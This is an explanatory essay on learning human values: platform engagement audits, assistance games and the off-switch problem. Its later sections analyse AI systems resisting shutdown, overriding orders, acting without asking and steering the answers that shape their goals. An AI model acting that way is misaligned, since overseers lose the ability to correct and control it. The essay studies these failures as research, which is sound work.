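Suppose the canteen worker takes a pastry at the counter, orders salad if someone asks the evening before, and never takes the soup when either is on offer. This rule ranks the pastry and the salad above the soup, but it doesn't rank them against each other because the worker's choices between them conflict. An analyst who wants to rank them needs grounds for discarding some of the choices, such as evidence that the worker misperceived the options at the counter. The analyst also has to decide which conditions are ancillary. The method therefore still relies on judgement, but it makes clear which steps require it.

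### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Online platforms face this problem because they decide what to show people largely from what people have done. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host may refill it out of kindness while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. To separate this mistake from the profit motive, they assume the platform wants only to make its users happy and measures their happiness by engagement.

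In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos. The user's reflective self gets an average value of v̄ from each item while its interest lasts. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Spending the same time elsewhere would be worth W per item. The impulsive self finds each item appealing with probability p, and when it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. They call p the content's "moreishness".

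A session has two parts. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. After that, the user is stuck until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. The expected value of a session, S, and its expected length, T, are therefore

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

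If the expected value is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all. With v̄ = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, making the content more moreish has this effect:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

The platform observes only the middle column. As it raises p, engagement grows until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement always gives the user zero value. Here that happens at 20 items per session.

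Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. If the platform leaves p at 0 and raises q to about 0.93 by making its content interesting for longer, sessions again reach about 14 items, but they are worth 14 to the user instead of 6. An observer who sees only session length can't tell the two cases apart.

Engagement may also be a good guide only up to a point. Suppose moreish content is also slightly better, so that v̄ = 2 + 0.4p. The user is then best off at p = 0.5, where a session has 11 items and is worth 11. A platform that maximises engagement would keep raising p beyond this point, until sessions had about 24 items and no value.

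Return visits are better evidence in this model, because the reflective self decides whether to come back. In 2024 Agarwal and colleagues built a recommender system on a similar idea, using the timing of users' returns to estimate whether they valued what they had seen.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, a normative assumption that isn't always right. Someone may resolve to read only serious news, for example, but be happier with the football clips they actually watch. Still, in their model, a platform with good intentions and unlimited data on session lengths can harm its users just by misreading what they do.

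### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested how far real users' engagement differs from what they say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the user, and the other contained the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets or spending two minutes on a tweet.

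A browser extension collected the ranked tweets while hiding them from the participants, who then saw the ranked and newest tweets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about its tone, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. The table gives the difference between the ranked and newest tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets normally vary.

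| What participants judged | Ranked tweets compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| The reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| The reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| The reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

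The second-to-last row is some evidence for revealed preference, since participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall to the newest tweets. But they wanted its political tweets less. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, but the extra time is weak evidence that they wanted the political content.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The top ten were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ten Twitter had picked. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones greatly reduced this problem,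 but that rule adds the designers' judgement to the users' answers.

What people say they want may also differ from what they value on reflection. Someone who says in a survey that they don't want to see a political opponent's tweet might agree, after more thought, that they ought to hear from opponents sometimes. Respondents may also get tired after 20 sets of questions, or give answers that make them look good. Milli and colleagues had only 20 tweets per person to re-rank, half picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose. Their participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. The audit gives good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ, but it can't show which is closer to what people value.

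### Likes, replies and curiosity

A newer audit by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a wider gap. It studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in late 2024, using a language model to score posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and comparing the scores with the values that users said they held. The values in posts from accounts that users followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with the users' own values, while the correlation for the values that the algorithm amplified was −0.15.

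The researchers also looked at what people did with the posts. In this table, 1 means perfect agreement with a person's stated values and −1 means perfect disagreement.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| What the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Likes and reposts were reasonable guides to people's values, but replies weren't, probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but Twitter's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A system that treats every reply as a sign of interest could keep showing people the kinds of posts they object to.

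This explanation is plausible but not proven. The engagement data came from just 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues call for experiments that test the cause directly. When they repeated the study, amplification again conflicted with Democrats' values (−0.20) but aligned slightly with Republicans' (0.04), so X's feed may not be misaligned for everyone.

Experiments that change people's feeds also suggest that time spent is a poor measure of value. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Stalinski randomly hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on those sites and more on others, and a separate survey experiment suggested that toxic content holds attention by making people curious. In a two-month experiment described by Northwestern University (2026), a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and the most prolific posters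 reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

Some people do say they prefer algorithmic feeds. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans overall preferred chronological feeds by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic ones by 44% to 38%. People may use social media more when the algorithm suits them, or heavy use may have changed what they like.

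### Preferences that change under the system's influence

A learner that also chooses what people see may be measuring preferences that it helped to create. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more, and their political opinions became more conservative on subjects such as the war in Ukraine.

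Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the first exposure has lasting effects on people's attitudes and on which accounts they follow. This could explain why earlier experiments that switched the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. It also means that once a learner has influenced someone, it can't always find out what they wanted beforehand by withdrawing and watching again.

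The audits have the same problem, because they treat the accounts people follow as deliberate choices, and the algorithm influences those choices too. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking also gradually changes which posts are available to everyone, including users of chronological feeds, because people who post learn what spreads.

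A value learner can handle some changes in preference by aiming for what the person would want if they were well informed. For example, someone might stop ordering a dish because they have found out that it makes them ill. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, regard this approach as a partial solution. It doesn't help when a person's tastes drift, or when they adapt to an addictive or oppressive environment, because the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones.

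Suppose someone currently values an evening at the piano at 5 and an evening of short videos at 3. A year of practice would change these values to 8 and 2, while a year of videos would change them to 1 and 9. By today's values, the person should practise. But a machine that maximises satisfaction at the end of the year would choose videos, because 9 is more than 8, and by then the person's behaviour would confirm that they love videos. These numbers don't determine which set of values the machine should use.

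Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see problems with the obvious ways to handle changing preferences. A machine that serves people's current preferences may still shift them in undesirable ways. Averaging over a person's past, present and future selves requires weights that nobody knows how to choose. Banning all influence on preferences would rule out even the influence of a good teacher. Designers would have to distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, which again requires a normative assumption.

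### Values that may not fit on one scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the assumption made so far, that each person has a reward function at any given moment, even if it is hidden or changing. They argue that people usually work out a preference when they need one, from reasons such as health, fairness or beauty. In their account, a person evaluates the options by each of these standards, weighs the standards against each other as far as possible, and then decides. If the weighing depends on the context, there may be no answer to how much someone prefers salad until they have to choose.

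They also think that some values can't be measured on a common scale. One of their examples is a person who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A reward function gives each option a number, so either one option is better or the two are equal. If they were equal, an extra €100 a year in the richer country would make moving the better choice. If the person still can't say which is better, no pair of numbers describes their preferences.

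Such a person may have a ranking but not have worked it out yet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences did seem incomplete, but an observer can't easily tell uncertainty from incomparability. A Boltzmann learner doesn't represent the difference. If people in this position split evenly between the two countries, it would infer that the options are equally good, and a machine planning with that estimate would treat the €100 as decisive.

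A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't easily represent the wish to keep a promise, because the promise was made in the past. A designer can fix this by including past promises in the description of the state, but has to think of doing so.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026; first version December 2025) goes further and argues that no fixed representation of values is enough to robustly align increasingly capable, autonomous AI. The paper combines three older problems. One is Hume's gap between facts and values, which Mindermann and Armstrong also invoked. Another is Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality conflict and have no common measure. The third is that an AI system changes the world in ways that alter what the values mean. For example, designers might require an assistant to get users' consent. If users come to trust the assistant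 so much that they approve whatever it proposes, their approval no longer means what the designers intended.

Spizzirri argues that the usual remedies for these problems undermine each other. A designer might handle conflicting values by keeping a separate score for each, but the scores will become outdated as their meanings change. Observing new behaviour doesn't solve this, because someone still has to decide what the behaviour shows about values. Spizzirri adds that regular retraining only replaces one fixed snapshot with a newer one.

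This is a good argument against treating any estimate of human values as final, but a weaker one against estimates that people keep revising. Spizzirri objects that a system with several separate scores must still weigh them whenever it acts, but people with conflicting values have to act too, and we don't usually conclude that they have no values. Spizzirri doesn't claim to prove that every fixed approach must fail, and proposes a system whose values keep developing through interaction, though it's still unclear whether anyone can build one.

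### Where a reward function is good enough

Critics of reward functions accept them for limited purposes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that people are usually willing to trade off their values when they buy groceries or plan a trip, so a single score can represent those preferences well enough. For example, a driver using Google Maps may have no general exchange rate between beauty and time, but can still decide whether a scenic road is worth five more minutes. Spizzirri likewise accepts fixed specifications for bounded tools that people monitor from outside.

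Reward functions are also more compact than richer descriptions of preferences, which makes them more practical. A complete list of someone's comparisons between possible futures could include every conflict and gap in their preferences, but it would be enormous and give little guidance in a new situation. A designer can keep some of this detail by using a separate reward for each value, or a range instead of a single number, and leave unclear cases to the person.

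Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that training language models on human feedback already works in this limited way. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not whether it makes their own lives better. The resulting scores can guide an assistant in that role without measuring everything the raters value. For general assistants, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest aiming for agreed standards of good assistance, including respecting a person's values and not pretending to know the answer to a hard choice.

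However, it isn't always obvious which tasks are limited. Ranking social media posts can have broad effects because people see the rankings every day, even though the task looks as narrow as choosing a route and a mistake about any one post hardly matters. On X, seven weeks of these rankings changed some users' political opinions.

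## What a machine does with its estimate, and when it stops accepting correction

A system that ranks posts acts on its estimate of what people want while it collects more evidence about them. In standard IRL, the learner first watches someone who ignores it and settles on a reward function, then acts without consulting anyone. A machine that works alongside people could do better, because they can teach it, answer its questions and stop it when it goes wrong. But a machine that maximises its estimate will let people stop it only if their intervention is worthwhile according to that estimate.

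### One reward, and one player who knows it

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described value learning as a game between a person and a machine, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here a_H is the person's action, a_R is the machine's, and θ stands for what the person values. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a prior over θ and updates it as the game goes on.

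The machine's goal is always to maximise the person's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what the reward is. It doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own. If someone wants coffee every morning, the machine should aim for that person to have coffee, rather than aim to have coffee itself.

Games in which the players know different things are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game, the only difference is that the person knows θ and the machine doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single imaginary planner, who doesn't know θ, can replace both players. At each step the planner gives the machine an action and gives the person a rule for what to do under each possible θ. The planner's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which part of the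 state is hidden. With 10 world states and 64 candidate reward functions, it has 640 states. The machine can discard the history of the game and keep only the current state and its posterior.

The reduced problem is exponentially easier than the general one, but it is still hard because the planner must choose among very many rules. Its solution is also the best that two perfectly coordinated players could do, and real people won't follow a rule that a computer has worked out for them.

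### Why a person should teach

Someone who knows that a machine is learning from them has a reason to behave differently. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the machine watches. The machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The machine begins by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

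Suppose θ is 0.49. A person who ignored the machine would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each item, worth 1. The machine would infer that θ is below 0.5, take the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the machine infers that they value both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Under the best joint plan, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

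Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated navigation task. In an ordinary demonstration, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the learner found out little about anywhere else. In a demonstration designed for teaching, the expert also visited the other good areas. Across 500 reward functions, learners that saw the teaching demonstrations had lower regret.

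This helps anyone training a robot, but it adds a source of misspecification. The usual behaviour models describe people who act as if nobody were learning from them, while experienced users have good reason to take the robot's learning into account.

### The value of a veto

The same framework gives an argument for why a machine might let people switch it off. In the model of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a machine is considering an action whose value to the person is U. The machine is unsure of U, but the person knows it. The machine can act at once, which is worth E[U] on average, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait. A rational person will let it go ahead if U is positive and switch it off if U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of whichever is larger, U or 0. The gain from waiting is therefore

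E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever U could be either positive or negative under the machine's estimate. The machine accepts the off switch because a person who uses it prevents an outcome that is also a loss by the machine's own objective.

How much the machine gains depends on how unsure it is. In the table, the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1. In the last column, the person is no longer assumed to be rational and gives the wrong answer equally often for good and bad actions.

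| Standard deviation of U | Chance that the action does harm | Gain from waiting | Error rate above which the machine stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 | 0.0002% |

The formula includes no penalty for asking. If each interruption carries a penalty of 0.01, the machine will ask in the first two rows and act without asking in the other two. In the last row, any penalty above two millionths removes the reason to defer.

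Ignoring an unreliable person is sometimes right. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Their model of human error is milder than the one in the table, since people in it rarely err when much is at stake, but it leads to the same trade-off between the machine's uncertainty and the person's mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that a machine dealing with an imperfectly rational person will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

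A designer might try to keep the machine open to correction by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes the machine less useful, because it ignores good evidence about what the person wants. The loss grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises two further difficulties. The first is that the machine may mishear the human's answer. In an example adapted from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice a hotel room. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because there is a 90% chance that Alice says yes, and the booking is then worth 45 on average. But if Rob mishears yes as no, or no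 as yes, more than about 1.2% of the time, asking is worth less than booking at once.

Neth also argues that a machine may not value information. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case sometimes does better, by its own standards, by avoiding evidence that might mislead it. Exact updating is also too slow to compute in large problems, so an advanced machine should have some doubt about whether it will update correctly. Any such doubt will make it prefer not to ask in some situations. It is unclear how often these situations would arise in practice, but the off-switch argument does not show that a machine will always defer.

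### When each side sees only part of the situation

The person in the off-switch game knows exactly what the action is worth. Outside the game, the person and the machine often each know something the other doesn't. The machine can then have reason to bypass the person, even if the person is perfectly rational and the machine knows their values.

Suppose a machine has one of two software updates ready for Alice's computer. It knows which update it has, but she sees only a request to install "an update". She knows whether her computer is old or new, and the machine doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are their values to her:

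| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Update A | +3 | −1 |
| Update B | −5 | +3 |

If the machine always asks, Alice will refuse on an old computer, where an unknown update is worth −1 on average, and accept on a new one, where it is worth +1. The average result is 0.5. The machine can do better by installing update A without asking and asking only about update B. Alice can then work out that any request is about B, and she accepts only on a new computer. This raises the average result to 1.25, the highest any plan can achieve. But when the computer is new and the update is A, the machine installs an update that Alice would have stopped.

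In this example the remedy is to name the update in the request. The machine would then always ask, and the average would rise to 1.5. The problem is harder to fix when the machine knows far more than it can explain in the time a person has to decide. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee that a machine in an assistance game shuts down when it should. Two of them are that the machine knows everything the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

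### Corrections that count as mistakes

So far we have assumed that the machine's uncertainty is accurate. But a learner with a wrong model of behaviour can become certain of a wrong estimate, and under the off-switch formula it then won't ask. After 10,000 lunches, for example, the learner that ignored the canteen worker's impulses would calculate almost no gain from checking its estimate, even though the worker really prefers salad.

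The worker can object anyway. But the learner interprets a correction as one more action, and its model already predicts that the worker will choose salad by mistake 20% of the time. If it treats "no, salad please" as another lunch choice, its estimate of the pastry's advantage falls only from 1.3863 to 1.3858.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied how this affects obedience. In its simulations, a person who makes Boltzmann-style mistakes gives an order at every step. The machine uses the orders to estimate the weights the person puts on ten features, then either follows the latest order or takes an action it estimates to be better. If the machine's model is correct, some disobedience is worthwhile. The best possible learner never does worse on average than a machine that follows every order, and as it learns it comes to obey only the correct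 orders.

The results change when the machine's list of features is wrong. A machine whose list included irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the right list, and still eventually gained the full benefit of acting on its own judgement. When the list was missing features, the machine was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than one that simply followed orders.

Some orders can become impossible for the machine to obey. Suppose a car can drive at slow, medium or fast speed, and every feature in the machine's model rises by equal steps from one speed to the next. Whatever the weights on those features, the best speed is then either slow or fast, unless all three are equally good. A passenger might still ask for medium speed, perhaps because of a feature the model leaves out. No candidate reward function ranks medium speed above both of the others, so the machine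 will always treat the request as an error.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming mistake could lead a machine to refuse to shut down. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and the faulty machine calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the machine chooses the risky action even though it is uncertain about θ, and nothing a person says about θ can change its choice.

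In 5% of games, θ = 1 and the faulty machine loses 50, an average loss of 2.5 across all games. The other 95% bring in at most 2 each, which is too little to make up for this. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the machine is free to weigh it like any other evidence. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure.

Programmers could instead make the machine obey the shutdown instruction unconditionally. In Carey's game, the person can then order the safe action first and a shutdown afterwards, and gets an average of 0.9. But the faulty machine will take any route it can find that avoids the point where the button works. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correct machine shut down and achieve nothing. A reward equal to what the machine expected from continuing works if avoiding the button leaves the machine slightly worse off, but fails if dismantling the button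 yields a small benefit, such as spare parts.

### A machine that expects to learn the rest

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out a more general objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. In its example, a machine thinks that one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, is right, and begins to pursue U₁. It then sees its programmers heading for the off switch and concludes that the right function must be U₂ or U₃, with equal probability.

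Suppose a compromise between U₂ and U₃ would score 50 out of 100 under either, and the programmers, acting without the machine, would score 70 under whichever is right. The machine should then let them switch it off, since 70 is better than 50, as in the off-switch argument. But it could instead prevent the shutdown, study people until it can identify the right function, and then pursue that one. If this would score 95, the machine will resist shutdown. It defers only while people know something that it can't find out by other means. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this limitation in *The Off-Switch Game*, where the person's decision is the machine's only source of information.

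Making a machine's uncertainty about human values impossible to resolve doesn't keep it open to correction. Once it has learned all it can, it will maximise the average of the remaining candidate utility functions, which is itself a fixed utility function. If it can foresee this, it already has reason to protect its ability to pursue that function.

If the right function is U₂ or U₃, the machine's resistance is good for people, who get 95 instead of 70. The resistance is dangerous when the right function isn't on the list. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. It asks for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and then has no reason to consult them again.

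### Keeping every possibility open

Russell, who helped develop assistance games, replied in the same post that such a machine has a badly designed prior, which gives zero probability to nearly everything people might want. He said a machine that starts with a weak prior and never rules out the true utility function would keep asking, observing and acting cautiously until the evidence led it to the truth.

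That advice about priors is sound, but a broad set of reward functions isn't enough, because a learner with a wrong model of behaviour can still reject the true reward function. The machine would also need a broad set of planners, and Mindermann and Armstrong proved that behaviour alone can't show which planner is right. Even to treat a veto as a sign that an action is bad, the machine has to assume that people usually veto what they dislike, and observation can't establish that. Carey adds that exact reasoning over every possible world and every possible set of values is far beyond any computer, so designers will have to leave some possibilities out.

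Yudkowsky argued that a machine stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which may be long before it is certain. He expects the machine's average estimate at that point to be far from what people value, under any learning rule anyone now knows how to write down.

Russell also argued that small errors are tolerable. By his reasoning, if the machine's function differs from the true one by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably much more than they could achieve alone. This is roughly true if the error is at most 0.1% for every outcome the machine could bring about. But Skalse and Abate's theorems show that a slight error in a behaviour model can produce a large error in the inferred rewards. An omission that makes no difference in ordinary life can also matter enormously in extreme situations, as with Hibbard's animatronic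 dolls.

Russell also addresses the possibility that a machine would resist shutdown in order to keep learning. He argues that people might object to the machine continuing to observe, for instance because it is blocking a railway line, so it should ask about that too. This restores the incentive to defer if the machine's beliefs about people's objections are accurate, but not if it is wrongly sure they have none.

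Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect that the machine's candidates are wrong. The machine obeys every order for an initial period, which was ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether an estimate based on each order alone would have led it to take the same action. If the machine has the right features, the actions should nearly always match. If they often don't, it probably lacks a feature and should stay obedient. In the simulation, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen later results when none were missing.

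The test catches orders that no candidate can explain. It would miss the canteen worker, because some candidate explains every choice of pastry or salad. Carey's general criticism applies here. A machine that can detect one kind of error in its model will still resist correction when the model has another kind.

Yudkowsky accepted that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, so looking for such a rule is progress. But he argued that a perfect rule would produce a machine that doesn't need correcting, which is different from one that accepts correction. He seems right, because uncertainty makes a machine accept correction on the questions its designers left open. People will most need the off switch when the designers settled a question they should have left open.

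### Influencing the evidence

A machine that learns its goals by asking people questions can also influence their answers. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives the examples of leading questions, ambiguous wording, and asking people when they are tired. Whether the machine has a reason to do this depends on how it calculates the value of learning.

Armstrong's example, borrowed from a comedy sketch, is a machine that gives equal probability to two theories, that cakes are good and that deaths are good. It can produce one cake or three deaths, and it can ask first which theory is right. Suppose it judges every outcome by its present, evenly divided values, so that one cake is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. If it asks, it will produce one cake or three deaths with equal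 probability, worth an average of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, so it will choose not to ask.

The machine's mistake is to judge future actions by its present values. If it instead judges each outcome by the values it will have good reason to hold at that point, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

A subtler version of the problem remains after this correction. Suppose the machine already knows that the answer will be "cake", but its rule is that only an answer it has actually heard can change its values. Asking would leave it with one cake, worth 1, while not asking would keep its values evenly divided and still be worth 1.5, so it avoids asking. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, it would instead seek the answer, and would give up something to make sure it got it.

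Armstrong's remedy is a condition called conservation of expected ethics. If P(C(u)) is the machine's probability that u is the correct utility function, then for every action a,

E[P(C(u)) | a] = P(C(u))

Although the machine can expect to learn something, it can't expect any action to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. If it knows the answer will be "cake", it must already believe "cake", so it gains nothing by staying silent. Armstrong shows that this condition must also hold given any fact the machine might learn. Otherwise the machine could, for example, avoid hearing that the right option is whichever one is harder to produce.

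A learner that treats a person's values as a fixed fact and updates on evidence by Bayes' rule meets the condition automatically. If it asks a leading question, it has to discount the answer. The incentive returns if the learner can predict that tired people say yes more often but still takes every yes at face value. It also returns if the learner's goal is to satisfy whatever preferences people end up with, as in the choice between the piano and short videos.

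Armstrong also describes an "indifferent" machine, which pursues one utility function until an approved change and another afterwards. A compensating reward ensures that it gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. Carey's example of the dismantled button shows how easily a simple version of this reward fails.

### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tackled a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them adds 1 point, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

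With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to do almost nothing, because its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues got it to contribute slightly more by rewarding it only for its own blocks. They warned that this could be dangerous, because an assistant with its own score might benefit from getting in the person's way.

AssistanceZero separates working out the person's goal from choosing its own actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions, much as a chess program does.

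The assistant also needs a model of the person to train with. Models based on the assumption that people build almost optimally predicted real people's actions very badly. They finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Models trained only to imitate recordings of people predicted actions well but built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. The best compromise combined imitation with planning, and Laidlaw and colleagues trained it on just 18 recorded sessions with five people.

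They compared the result with two assistants trained in ways that resemble the early stages of training a language model. One predicted what the builder would do next, and the other also learned to imitate an expert human helper. All three worked with the same simulated person on houses they hadn't seen in training.

| Assistant | Actions the simulated person needed | Share of the house the assistant built |
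|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If the assistant had built a wall too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

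This is strong evidence that assistance games can be solved at a useful scale, but it is little evidence about what happens when the assistant's model of people's values is wrong. The participants had a definite plan, which the game displayed as a transparent overlay, and the scoring rule measured exactly how close they were to it. The assistant learned quickly from a removed block because it correctly modelled what removing a block means. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare their method with full training from human feedback, which is hard to apply to this game.

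They suggest training language models in a similar way, with chat messages as the actions and a task that only the simulated user knows. A coding assistant could be scored on tests hidden from the user, which would give it a reason to ask questions and fix bugs the user hasn't noticed. Someone would still have to write tests that capture what the user wants.

Two papers from 2026 examine how much computation these games require. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a class of games that a machine can solve exactly while working with someone, provided that one step is enough to resolve its uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who improve their strategies over many rounds. With its efficient algorithms, their average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair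 of strategies would have earned. If a widely held conjecture about the limits of computation is true, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game.

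## What evidence beyond actions can add

The builders in the Minecraft game could guide their assistant only by placing and removing blocks. In most other settings, people can also say what they believe and want, and a machine can time their decisions or ask them questions. This evidence can settle questions that observing more actions would leave open. But to use it, the machine needs a model of how values affect people's answers and hesitation, as well as their actions.

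### Asking what someone believes

For the canteen worker who suspected that the salad was spoiled, the observer had one equation and two unknowns, the value of a fresh salad and the worker's estimate of the chance that a salad is spoiled. The observer can ask the worker for that estimate. If the worker says 30%, a fresh salad is worth 2.31 more to them than a pastry. A rough answer is enough to show that the worker prefers a fresh salad, because it is worth between 1.48 and 3.25 more than a pastry if their true belief is anywhere between 25% and 35%.

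The observer now has to assume that the worker's stated belief also guides their choice at the counter. Someone who once fell ill might put the risk at 5% when asked, but still avoid the salad at lunchtime out of fear. An observer who relied on the 5% would infer that a fresh salad is worth 0.94 less than a pastry, and the canteen might drop a dish the worker would love.

Information about someone's values can also help a machine work out their beliefs. In the example of the can of anchovies, de Font-Reaulx points out that prior information that Ben hates anchovies would be evidence that he chose the can by mistake.

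### Speech is behaviour too

A worker who grabs pastries on impulse three days out of four can leave the same record as one who simply prefers them. The obvious solution is to ask which dish they prefer. By Bayes' rule, hearing "salad" multiplies the odds that the worker prefers salad by

P(says salad | prefers salad) / P(says salad | prefers pastry)

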